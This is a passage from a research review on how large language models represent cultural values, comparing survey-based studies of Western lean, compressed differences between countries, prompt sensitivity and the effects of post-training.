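| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% |

These figures probably overstate the lag. A placement can match a wave before the latest one but not after it, because no later survey exists. Random errors alone would therefore produce an average lag above zero. Claude's placements were on average 0.180 units from the latest wave and 0.184 from the one before it, a difference too small to indicate much about which wave they reflect. But the oldest waves fit worst for every model, so the models describe the recent past rather than the 1990s.

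Naming the year of the latest survey changed the average error by less than 0.01 units for every model. The models also understated change over time in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction. Their answers typically moved between 45 percent (Claude) and 68 percent (Qwen) as far as the survey results did. In the four countries that had barely changed, all the models showed more movement than the surveys did.

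Six countries had reversed direction. The four models reproduced these reversals in four of 24 cases: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan. Since most countries drifted towards secular and self-expression values, a model could get the general direction right without matching when each country changed. The researchers tested this by shuffling the periods in each model's answers. Only Gemini's original answers matched the real timing better than its shuffled answers in every version of the test.

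The result was similar for everyday norms. Eriksson and colleagues had their models estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated change with the change measured between two surveys of 26 societies. The models got the direction of change right for 46 to 65 percent of scenarios. Always guessing that norms had become more permissive would have been right for 56 percent, and only Gemini did better.

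An outdated map of national values would also place countries too close together if their values have since diverged. Daryani and colleagues cite evidence that values have diverged worldwide over the past four decades, but they did not calculate how much of the compression this could explain. It probably explains little, because countries' relative positions change slowly and most of the eight spread ratios show little compression.

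### Moral judgements in the languages of the surveys

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024, since replaced by newer ones) 13 questions about whether actions can be justified. They asked each question ten times in every language used in the World Values Survey and European Values Study, without telling the model which country they were interested in. A country's score was the average for its languages, weighted by how many people had answered the surveys in each. Canada's score, for example, was weighted 77 percent English and 23 percent French.

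For every pair of countries, the researchers subtracted the distance in the model's answers from the distance in the surveys. Distances between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world mostly shrank. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language. This combination makes groups overlap. The researchers show the changes in a coloured matrix and don't report an average, so the result can't be compared directly with the spread ratios of the other two studies.

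The exception for shared languages follows from the method. Twelve countries and territories, including Mexico and Argentina, used only Spanish questionnaires, so they all have the same model score. Seven countries that used only Arabic questionnaires, including Morocco, Egypt and Iraq, also share one score. The distances within each set are zero by construction, so they don't show whether the model can distinguish Mexicans from Argentines.

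The study also divides the questions into four subjects, but its text is inconsistent about the direction of the results. The study defines a difference as the survey average minus the model's answer. If people in a country average 2 for the justifiability of divorce and the model answers 6, the difference is −4, so a negative number means the model is more permissive than the people. The table follows this definition and marks where the study's text departs from it.

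| Subject | Model compared with people | Differences between countries | Problem in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking: bribes, tax cheating, fare dodging, false benefit claims | Stricter almost everywhere | Almost vanish | Calls the differences negative, but they should be positive |
| Personal and bioethical: homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | More permissive outside WEIRD countries | Much smaller, close to WEIRD levels | Calls the model "more restrictive" there |
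| Public order: death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More permissive outside WEIRD countries | No clear pattern | Reports a consistent shift, then denies a strong or systematic one |
| Political violence | More permissive | Larger than in the surveys | None |

The mistake about personal and bioethical questions matters most because it reverses the meaning of the result. The reported differences are negative, so the model is more permissive. The paper's discussion also describes the model's answers as moving towards those of WEIRD countries, where people accept these behaviours more. "More restrictive" is therefore almost certainly a slip, and the corrected result fits the Western lean that other studies have found.

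Vicario and colleagues attribute most of the convergence between WEIRD and other countries to this one subject. On rule-breaking, the model condemned everything in nearly every language, which made countries alike without moving the rest of the world towards the West in particular. The result for political violence comes from a single question, but it shows that the same model can shrink differences on one subject and enlarge them on another.

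### Language, subject and format as explanations

The three studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Everyday norms | Value map | Moral judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 150 behaviours in specific situations | Ten on religion, morality, politics and well-being | 13 on whether actions are justifiable |
| Clue to the country | Its name | Its name | Its languages |
| Answer requested | The average rating | The share of people choosing each option | One rating |
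| Models | Four, from 2025 and 2026 | Four, from 2026 | One, from 2024 |
| Compression | Strong | In three of eight ratios | Between WEIRD and other countries |

Naming the country probably explains much of the difference between the value map and the moral judgements. In a direct test by Daryani and colleagues, adding a country's name moved the models' placements by an average of 0.39 to 0.55 units and cut the error by 0.32 to 0.38. The prompts given to GPT-4o-mini never named a country. The subject of the questions can't be the main reason for the difference, because homosexuality and abortion are among the questions on which GPT-4o-mini converged most, and both also count towards the map. GPT-4o-mini's age and size may have played a part. None of the three studies put the same moral questions to one model both with the country named and with only the language changed.

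This can't explain why everyday norms came out so much more compressed than positions on the map, since both prompts named the place. A better candidate is how much people write about each subject. Newspapers and encyclopedias often discuss what a nation thinks about religion or abortion, but they rarely mention whether its people mind someone singing on a bus. The models' better results for kissing and flirting fit this explanation, and Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the preregistered link with vulgarity in three models. But that test measured how well the models ranked societies, not how far apart they placed them, and how vulgar people find a behaviour is only a rough stand-in for how much they write about it.

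In a study that used no value survey, models also understated how much countries differ in the way people ask questions, a habit few people write about. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that six models wrote in the role of someone from each country. They scored the style of the questions, such as how ambiguous or open-ended they were. The standard deviation across countries was 0.029 for the models and 0.0785 for people, a ratio of 0.37. Machine translation of the human questions could have added to the differences between countries, so the true ratio may be higher.

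Well-known attitudes can be compressed too, at least in small models. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two models play respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries and answer 42 questions on topics such as trust, immigration and happiness. For the smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the spread ratio was 0.22 when the prompt gave only the country and 0.28 when it also described the respondent in detail. On 41 of the 42 questions, a simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results was closer to the real national averages than the model's answers were. Both models, however, are far smaller than those in the everyday-norms and value-map studies.

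The answer format may be another cause. Daryani and colleagues asked for the share of people who would choose each option, which lets a model express small differences between countries. A model that plays one typical person has to pick a single option. If two countries average 2.1 and 2.4 on a four-point question, the most likely answer for both is 2, and the difference disappears. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports results consistent with this. It used the same value map but had models answer as someone from each country, and the answers consistently fell short of the country's real position.

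Rounding can't explain the result for everyday norms, because those models could answer with decimals. No study here asked the same models the same questions in both forms and compared the spread ratios, so this explanation remains largely untested. The everyday-norms study tested a new scale and a direct question, and Wang compared scales that showed only numbers with scales that also described the two ends in words. With numbers alone, the model tended to rank countries backwards on questions where a high number meant disagreement, and the descriptions largely corrected this. Wang did not measure whether the descriptions also changed how far apart the model placed the countries.

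### Memory, averaging and simulated people

The survey results may also have been in the models' training data. The World Values Survey has published its questions and national averages for decades, while the everyday-norms survey ended only in 2024. A model could therefore do well on the map by reproducing memorized results and poorly on everyday norms because its training data included few of those results. No one has tested this by comparing models' accuracy on published and unpublished results for similar questions.

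Daryani and colleagues found almost no improvement when the prompt named the survey year. This counts against simple recall, because a model that had memorised the survey tables should do better when given the year. A model could still remember a country's general position without the date. Wang also points out that a match with national averages doesn't by itself show whether a model learned them from surveys, online discussion or stereotypes.

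Part of the conflict may come from differences in how the studies calculated spread, which none of them checked. The everyday-norms study calculated a spread ratio for each scenario and then averaged the ratios. The map study averaged several questions into each axis and then calculated one ratio. The second method can hide compression if a model treats each country as uniformly liberal or uniformly conservative.

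Suppose an axis averages five questions with equal spread, and national answers to any two of them correlate at 0.5 in the survey but at 0.9 in the model. The spread ratio for the axis would be 1 even if the model's spread on each question were only 81 percent of the survey's, or as low as 77 percent if the model's answers correlated perfectly. In this example, averaging could hide moderate compression, but not ratios as low as those for everyday norms.

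A study of simulated individuals seems to contradict the evidence of compression. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer 16 World Values Survey questions as people from different countries, using both single answers and probabilities. Group membership, such as nationality, explained far more of the variation in the models' answers than in those of real people.

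The two findings are compatible because the measure is country's share of the total variation. Suppose national averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and individuals within each country have a standard deviation of 2. Country then explains about 6 percent of the variation. If a model halves the standard deviation between countries to 0.25 but reduces the one within countries to 0.2, country explains about 61 percent. Nationality then seems about ten times as important, even though the national averages have moved closer together.

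Chen and colleagues also found that the models enlarged the gaps between groups two to four times. Small samples may explain part of this. The study had about 91 simulated answers per question, which would be fewer than two per country if spread over all 63 countries in the survey data, while the human averages came from the full survey. Averages of one or two answers vary a lot by chance, which makes the gaps between countries look wider than they would with more answers.

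## How much of the measured bias comes from the questionnaire?

A model's place on a value map may reflect how researchers asked the questions as well as what the model learned. In tests, small changes in a prompt can move a model a long way on the map, but seldom out of the half that represents self-expression values.

### Thirty prompts for the same ten questions

Tao and colleagues averaged each model's position over ten wordings of their prompt, which hides how much the position varied between wordings. Nguyen and Ahmad measured this variation in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, which repeated the map study with twelve models. All the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 date from 2023 or 2024, and most are small.

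Each model answered the ten map questions under 30 prompts, made by combining ten wordings like Tao and colleagues' with three tones. The standard tone copied the original prompt, the friendly one invited "honest thoughts", and the combative one asked the model to answer "directly and decisively". Separately, the researchers sent the first prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that control the element of chance in a model's reply. They then calculated a ratio for each model and question:

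- noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation across seeds + standard deviation across prompts) ÷ standard deviation of the average answers of all the models

For example, Google's Gemma 2 2B rated the importance of God from 1 to 10. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.62 across seeds and 1.52 across prompts, which add up to 3.14. The models' average answers had a standard deviation of 1.90, so the ratio is 3.14 ÷ 1.90, or 1.65. When the ratio is above 1, asking the model once can't reliably distinguish it from the group average.

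The ratio was above 1 in 49 (42 percent) of the 117 model-question pairs that had enough answers. The abortion question was the noisiest, with a median ratio of 1.38.

| Model | Horizontal position (right = self-expression) | Vertical position (up = secular-rational) | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 |
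| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 |

Under the standard tone, all ten models on the map, including the Chinese-built Qwen and Yi models, are in the self-expression half. They are scattered vertically, with six in the secular half and four in the traditional half. The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and AceGPT-7B, refused too many questions to be placed on the map.

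Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, about as far as some countries are from one another, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tones moved the models further towards self-expression and secular values, so the neutral tone didn't create the lean towards those values.

### What the ratio can and can't establish

Adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise if chance and wording act independently. The usual formula for independent errors takes the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations, which would lower Gemma's ratio to 1.17. About 37 of the 117 pairs in the study's published figures, just under a third, would still have a ratio above 1 under this formula.

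Some of the inputs are also doubtful. Anthropic doesn't let users set a seed, so Claude's variation across seeds counts as zero and its ratios are minimums. The highest ratio, 5.56 for AceGPT on abortion, is based on only five usable answers across seeds and nine across prompts.

A bigger limitation is that the "signal" is the spread between models, not between countries. Suppose the models' average answers on homosexuality all fell between 8 and 9 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each model's own answers varied by 0.5. The ratio would be about 1.7, which counts as a failure, but every answer would be far from the lowest national averages, which are below 2. A high ratio therefore means that researchers can't tell the models apart, though they may still be able to tell the models' answers from those of Jordanians.

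A low ratio does not make a position meaningful either. Qwen2.5-3B was the steadiest model in the study, but its vertical position is so high that it falls outside the plotted map. Nguyen and Ahmad describe the ratio as a check of reliability, or consistency, not of whether the answers express anything like a culture.

### Habits that can look like values

None of the 30 prompts changed the order of the answers, though order could affect the results. In the question texts, the self-expression answer comes first for happiness, trust and petitions, while the traditional answer comes first for authority and national pride. A model that favours the first option would shift right and down, where four of the ten models are. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which 43 models tended to pick the option labelled A. After the researchers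 corrected for order and labels, the models' survey answers looked increasingly random.

But the order of the answer options can't explain all of the measured bias. The scale for homosexuality starts at "never justifiable", yet GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B chose 10, the opposite end, every time they answered.

Models also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Didenko and colleagues report that Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires, many of which include both statements and their opposites. People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other, so their scores on the two correlate at between −0.69 and −0.82, whereas the models' scores correlated at between +0.61 and +0.81. A model could therefore score as tolerant on a questionnaire that includes only statements favouring tolerance, even if it would also have agreed with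 their opposites.

### Stability, extrapolation and steering

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the broadest version of the objection in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested three assumptions behind research on models' cultural values, using five models that were leading at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all five.

The first assumption is that a model's answers stay stable when only the format changes. The researchers took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversed the order of the options, and asked for either a number or the full text of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Listing "very important" last instead of first could therefore shift an answer by more than the typical difference between countries.

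They also tested stability with a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating significantly changed their preferences on three dimensions, and so did changing their role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. This is weaker evidence of unstable values, because liking an assertive cover letter isn't the same as valuing individualism, and a coach may have good reason to judge a letter differently from an employer.

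The second assumption is that a model's match with a culture on a few dimensions predicts its match on the rest. The researchers had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries, grouped the countries by all six dimensions, and checked whether one or two dimensions gave the same groups. The groups matched little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so this result reflects Hofstede's dimensions more than the models. It is still a reason not to call a model "Western" based on only one or two dimensions.

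Third, Khan and colleagues tested whether prompts can make a model answer like people from a particular country. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from those of the 15 countries tested as the countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times.

The comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are, because it sets a model's single answer against national averages, which can fall between two options. If two countries average 2.4 and 2.6 on a four-point question, they are 0.2 apart, but a model that must choose a whole number is at least 0.4 from both. Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the share of people choosing each option. Their models clearly did better when given the country's name.

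### Refusals and forced choices

Refusals remove the questions that best separate cultures. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts. AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, was the only model in the study built for Arabic speakers. It refused the question on national pride, so the finding that every model on the map leans towards self-expression does not cover it.

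Rewording a question to avoid refusals can raise its noise-to-signal ratio. To get answers from AceGPT, Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" in a person's life. That wording had a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.45, the highest of the ten questions. When they went back to the survey's own wording, "How important is God", the ratio fell to 0.95.

Researchers can also force an answer by leaving out a neutral option, but this can create a preference the model would not otherwise express. Khan and colleagues examined Mazeika and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They had the model compare lives for every pairing of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option every time.

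Either format could mislead. The four-point scale may turn a trivial tendency into a ranking of nations. "No preference" may be a reply the model has learned to give to sensitive questions, and it may not show what the model would do if it had to choose. For decisions that allow no neutral answer, such as which of two patients to treat first, the four-point scale may be the better guide because it forces a choice.

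A compromise is to describe a concrete situation with two reasonable courses of action. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often give neutral or safety-minded answers to direct survey questions. The researchers turned World Values Survey questions into two-option scenarios and found that, for most of the values tested, people's survey answers predicted their choices in the scenarios.

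Scenarios also seem to avoid most refusals. Didenko and colleagues gave 224 scenarios to 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of 148,500 English replies, fewer than 2 percent were unusable and 51 were explicit refusals.

### Judging is different from acting

Didenko and colleagues designed their scenarios to test whether a model's values depend on its role. In some scenarios the model judged another person's behaviour, while in others it gave advice, chose on someone's behalf or carried out the decision itself as an agent. Each scenario offered a choice between a secular or freedom-minded option and a religious or obedient one.

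| Role | Share of secular or freedom-minded choices |
|---|---|
| Judging another person | 80% |
| Advising | 67% |
| Choosing for someone | 62% |
| Acting as an agent | 57% |

A survey question about whether something is justifiable is closest to the first role, in which the models looked most liberal, so a questionnaire may overstate how liberal a model would be when it acts. The effect of the role differed greatly between models. On the axis from obedience to freedom, the share varied across roles by 46 percentage points for the Russian model GigaChat 2 Max, but by only 7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

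The models' ranking was more stable than their scores, particularly at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in all four roles on both axes, while some models in the middle moved 9 to 14 places.

Each role had its own scenarios, so some of the difference between roles in these results may come from the situations. The order of the options also never changed, and the secular or freedom-minded option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look more liberal than it is. A pilot test found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers no longer have its details. No people answered the scenarios, so the percentages can't show which country a model resembles.

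Didenko and colleagues review other studies in which questionnaires predicted behaviour poorly. In one, by Kovač and colleagues, the values that models expressed correlated at less than 0.3 with their choices in a donation task. In another, STONIC, models answered a values questionnaire and completed descriptions of situations in their own words. The median correlation between the two was 0.04.

### Comparing long texts

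Researchers can also drop the questionnaire. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) introduced DOVE, a method that compares what people and models write. The researchers collected 15,213 blog posts, essays and other texts by people in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States, on 824 topics such as what makes a good partner. Twelve small open models, three from each country, wrote about the same topics.

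GPT-5.2 listed the values that each text endorsed, and the researchers matched these to a codebook of 213 values, such as "Filial Devotion" and "Personal Freedom". An American's blog post about the afterlife, for example, was scored as 29 percent personal freedom, 24 percent embracing uncertainty and smaller shares of other values. DOVE then calculates how much the model's mix of values would have to change to match the country's. Shifting weight between two values counts as a small change if they have similar meanings and often appear together, so a model isn't penalised much for stressing "mutual support" where people stress "mutual care".

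To check the method, Lee and colleagues told a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to write as a person from each country. The match between its texts and those from the named country rose by 5.6 percent on average, while a score based on World Values Survey questions rose by less than 0.1 percent. Almost all of the gain in text match came from China, where it rose by 20.3 percent. The match rose by about 2 percent each for South Korea and Japan and fell by 2.2 percent for the United States.

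The researchers also tested whether the scores predict how well models recognise offensive language in each country. The average correlation was 0.32, the highest of the six methods they compared. With only 12 models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, and recognising offensive language is at best an indirect test of a model's values.

The scores for individual countries are weak evidence against a Western lean, because their order changes with the topics and the method of comparison. All 12 models matched South Korean texts best, and nine matched American texts worst. The average scores were 60.9 for South Korea, 58.0 for Japan, 52.7 for China and 52.3 for the United States. Lee and colleagues draw no conclusion from this order. The sources differ between countries, with petitions among the South Korean texts, for example, and Stack Exchange answers among the American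 ones. When the researchers used only a fifth of the topics, nine of the 12 models matched China best. When they compared the texts directly, without the codebook, every model matched China and the United States better than Japan and South Korea.

DOVE also has no texts from Northern Europe, the region that default answers resemble most in surveys, so it can't confirm or refute the main finding about Western bias. But it shows that open-ended methods have a problem similar to that of questionnaires, because the choice of texts and topics can change which country a model seems to resemble.

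### Which claims survive

The general direction of the default answers is well supported. Nguyen and Ahmad found all ten models in the same half of the map, whereas random noise would scatter them across both halves. A shared habit, such as picking the first option, could still push all the models the same way, so evidence from other questionnaires is more useful than repeating this one. Wightman and colleagues used a different survey, a different scoring method and newer models, and still found that the answers matched Scandinavia better than the Balkans.

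Claims about a model's exact position are much weaker. Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o about 0.45 units from the reference position they took from Tao and colleagues. That is close for a replication, but in the original study GPT-4o was only 0.01 units closer to Finland, its nearest country, than to Andorra. Calling GPT-4o "Finnish" on this basis would be a mistake, though placing it far from Jordan is reasonable. The vertical axis deserves particular caution, because models with similar scores on self-expression are far apart on religion and authority.

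Nguyen and Ahmad recommend that researchers fix their prompts in advance, report the uncertainty around each position, and drop questions with a ratio above 1. The first two are sensible, but the third would place each model using a different set of questions, so the models' positions would no longer be comparable. It would also remove questions on which the models agree, even when they all differ from most of the world. Reversing the answer options and averaging over several tones would reduce the noise without discarding that evidence.

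## Why do models lean West and make other cultures look alike?

No single cause explains both the Western lean and the overlap between cultures. The lean probably starts with the training text, much of which is in English and from rich countries, and post-training then makes the answers more uniform. The overlap seems to arise more because models have little information about particular cultures, although they sometimes fail to use information they do have. Most of the evidence is indirect because developers publish little about their training data.

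### Why the two faults can have different causes

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer point out that a model can favour one outlook by default and still express the opposite one accurately when asked. Such a model could default to Western values and still describe other cultures as distinct from one another. Conversely, a model with no Western lean could give Algeria and Saudi Arabia overlapping value profiles because it has learned little that distinguishes them.

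A default can also contribute to overlap, if the model starts from it and adjusts too little for the country in the prompt:

- model's placement = default + share × (real position − default)

If the share is 0.5 for every country, all the distances halve, which is compression without overlap. Uneven shares do more damage. Suppose the default is at 1.0 on some axis, two countries in one zone are really at −1.5 and −1.4, and a country in another zone is at −0.5. The model represents the country at −1.4 well (a share of 0.9) and the other two poorly (0.2). It places the country at −1.4 at −1.16, the one at −1.5 at 0.5, and the one at −0.5 at 0.7. The country really at −1.5 is now 0.2 from the country in the other zone and 1.66 from its own neighbour. Nobody has estimated these shares for a real model, so this is only a possible mechanism.

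### National wealth and training text

English and Western perspectives dominate most large collections of training text, according to *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025). Since a model learns by predicting text, it should tend to reproduce the views that appear most often in its training text. This is hard to test because most text has no record of its writer's nationality or income, so researchers use national statistics as stand-ins.

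Atari and colleagues could not tell whether GPT's answers matched those of rich countries or culturally Western ones. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Whose Values Prevail?*. They compared the answers of GPT-3.5 Instruct, a now-obsolete model, to 47 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 64 countries and territories. They also scored each place on the five parts of WEIRD: whether it is Western, and its years of schooling, industrial performance, income per head and political rights.

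Places with higher scores generally matched the model more closely, but the five scores are also correlated with each other. When the researchers put all five into one regression, only income (−0.47, *p* = 0.004) and being Western (−0.32, *p* = 0.047) still predicted a smaller distance from the model.

Qi and colleagues conclude that wealth is the strongest predictor, but the two coefficients aren't directly comparable. The wealth coefficient is the change for one standard deviation of income. The Western coefficient is half the gap between Western and other places, because the researchers coded them as 1 and −1, so the full gap is 0.64. The result is better evidence that wealth matters independently of being Western than that it matters more than being Western.

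They then tested three proxies for a country's share of the training text: its number of internet users, the percentage of its people online, and a rating of its internet freedom. The number of users did not correlate with the match, which counts against the idea that the quantity of text alone determines it. Internet freedom accounted for roughly a quarter of the effect of income, while the percentage online accounted for no significant part of it. The internet freedom result is ambiguous because people in countries with a free internet also tend to hold self-expression values, which a model might favour for reasons unrelated to its training text.

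Wealth could itself be a proxy for another factor, such as how typical a society's norms are, as Eriksson and colleagues suggested in their study of everyday norms.

### Ten models and twenty countries

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested five American and five Chinese models, all since replaced by newer ones. Each model answered Hofstede's 24-question survey as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The models placed all the countries close together, near the middle of almost every dimension, whereas the countries are widely spread in Hofstede's own results.

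This bunching makes a plain measure of accuracy misleading. India, for example, came closest to its survey scores, but only because its real scores are already near the global average. The researchers therefore used a ratio:

- deviation ratio = the country's distance from the global average in the survey ÷ the model's distance from the country's survey scores

The United States had by far the highest ratio (1.99), followed by Germany (1.13), Japan (1.03), and India and Spain (both 1.02). The other 15 countries were below 1, with Portugal (0.62) and Bangladesh (0.59) the lowest. A model that gave every country the global average would score 1, because the two distances would be equal. For those 15 countries, the models would have done better by ignoring the country's name and answering with the global average.

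Some of the overlap between cultures may come from Hofstede's scoring. Each dimension's score is a weighted sum of differences between pairs of answers, plus a constant. If a model answers "very important" to every question, the differences are all zero and every country it simulates gets the same score. A model that tends to give similar answers to different questions would therefore make cultures appear to overlap.

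The ratio correlated strongly with the size of a country's economy and with the share of web content in its main language. But the United States was far ahead of every other country on both web content and the ratio, and one extreme point can produce a strong correlation by itself. The web content measure also counts all English pages toward the United States, including those written in Britain or the Philippines. These correlations are therefore consistent with the training-text explanation but add little support for it.

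### Models built outside the West

Sukiennik and colleagues found that the Chinese models matched the United States better than they matched China, and even better than the American models matched the United States. Nguyen and Ahmad also found Chinese-built models in the self-expression half of the value map. These findings suggest that training text alone does not set a model's values, since models built for other countries should then lean towards those countries.

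*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* included one Arabic-focused model, AceGPT, which refused too many questions to have a proper position. As a rough check, the study filled in AceGPT's missing answer on national pride with the scale's midpoint. The model then landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. The study does not treat this as a real measurement, and it asked every question in English, which may have hidden values that an Arabic prompt would bring out. However, Naous and colleagues found that Arabic-focused models still favoured Western names and settings when prompted in Arabic. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports that efforts in Sweden and Japan to train models for one culture also had limited results.

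A developer's location is a poor guide to what its models were trained on. In *The Culture Within*, Arif and colleagues compared how Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen represent 75 countries internally. The distances between countries correlated at 0.70 to 0.86 between models, and those in Qwen, the Chinese model, matched Llama's more closely than Gemma's did. The researchers think the most likely reason is that all three models were trained on similar descriptions of these countries.

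Where a model was developed may still make some difference. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models consistently put individual values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured relational values such as harmony. They attribute this to both the original training text and later human feedback, but comparing finished models can't show which stage was responsible.

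Their finding is compatible with the others. Suppose that on a scale from harmony (0) to autonomy (10), Chinese people average 3 and Americans 8, while a Chinese model scores 6 and an American one 9. The Chinese model's score is closer to harmony than the American model's, but it is still closer to the American average than to the Chinese average.

### How post-training could narrow the answers

Post-training often rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Dierking and colleagues show how this can turn a slight preference into a nearly fixed answer. If every answer expressing one view earns the same small amount of extra reward, the best policy for the model is:

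- new odds of the favoured view = old odds × *e*^(*β* × extra reward)

Here *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give an individualist or a collectivist answer, and individualist answers earn 0.1 more reward. After training, it gives the individualist answer 73 percent of the time if *β* is 10 and more than 99 percent of the time if *β* is 50, even though the raters' preference is the same in both cases.

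The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of each of Hofstede's six dimensions, using everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics left out of the training. With more training, they became worse at answering from the other side when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer recognise which action matched the other side. Further training on recognition alone raised Llama's success at both recognising and choosing that action from near zero to over 90 percent, and largely preserved its default preference for the trained side.

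This is good evidence that post-training can cause both the Western lean and the similarity between other cultures, and that one can occur without the other. It doesn't show how often this happens in commercial models, whose developers train them for many aims at once.

Raters can also make a model's answers more typical without favouring any culture. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which raters preferred familiar text, a preference that leads models towards a few safe answers. What counts as familiar presumably depends on who the raters are.

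Raters' measured preferences also depend on which answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked people in several countries to compare a set of answers. When the set included the usual answer from Llama 3.3 70B, which nearly always reflected self-expression values, people's measured preferences shifted towards self-expression. Raters who prefer a traditional answer can't choose one if no model has written it.

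### The same model before and after

A direct test compares one model at successive stages of training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) does this with Llama 3.1 70B and Tulu 3, a series of models another team made from it. Each version answered as World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries, using a short description of each person's age, country, religion and general outlook. The table shows the spread of each version's answers within each country, divided by the spread among real respondents.

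| Stage | All countries | WEIRD countries | Other countries | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After learning from example replies | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After learning from preferred replies | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
| Final version | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |

The first stage of post-training halved the spread and opened a gap between WEIRD countries and the rest, and later stages changed little. After the first stage, simulated Nigerians or Indonesians resembled their compatriots much more than simulated Australians resembled theirs.

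However, much of the base model's variety could be random rather than a reflection of real knowledge. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6 percent of the time, more often than any of the four versions. The base model also received a differently formatted prompt. More importantly, the figures on variety describe differences among people within a country, so they can't show whether countries moved closer together.

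Differences between countries do disappear on one question. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, GPT-4o answered "never" for every simulated respondent in every country. Survey respondents averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. GPT-4o-mini's condemnation of bribery and tax cheating had a similar effect in the study by Vicario and colleagues. Developers have good reasons to train a model to condemn domestic violence, but the same training can make it bad at reporting what people in a country think.

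In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also found that learning from example replies had the largest effect, this time on the positions models take. They trained small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tracked their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points in one Llama model, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on a different set, Alpaca, barely changed the neutral share and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

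Training on preferred answers usually changed these positions less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. When the researchers created pairs with clearly different values, this training could change the positions too.

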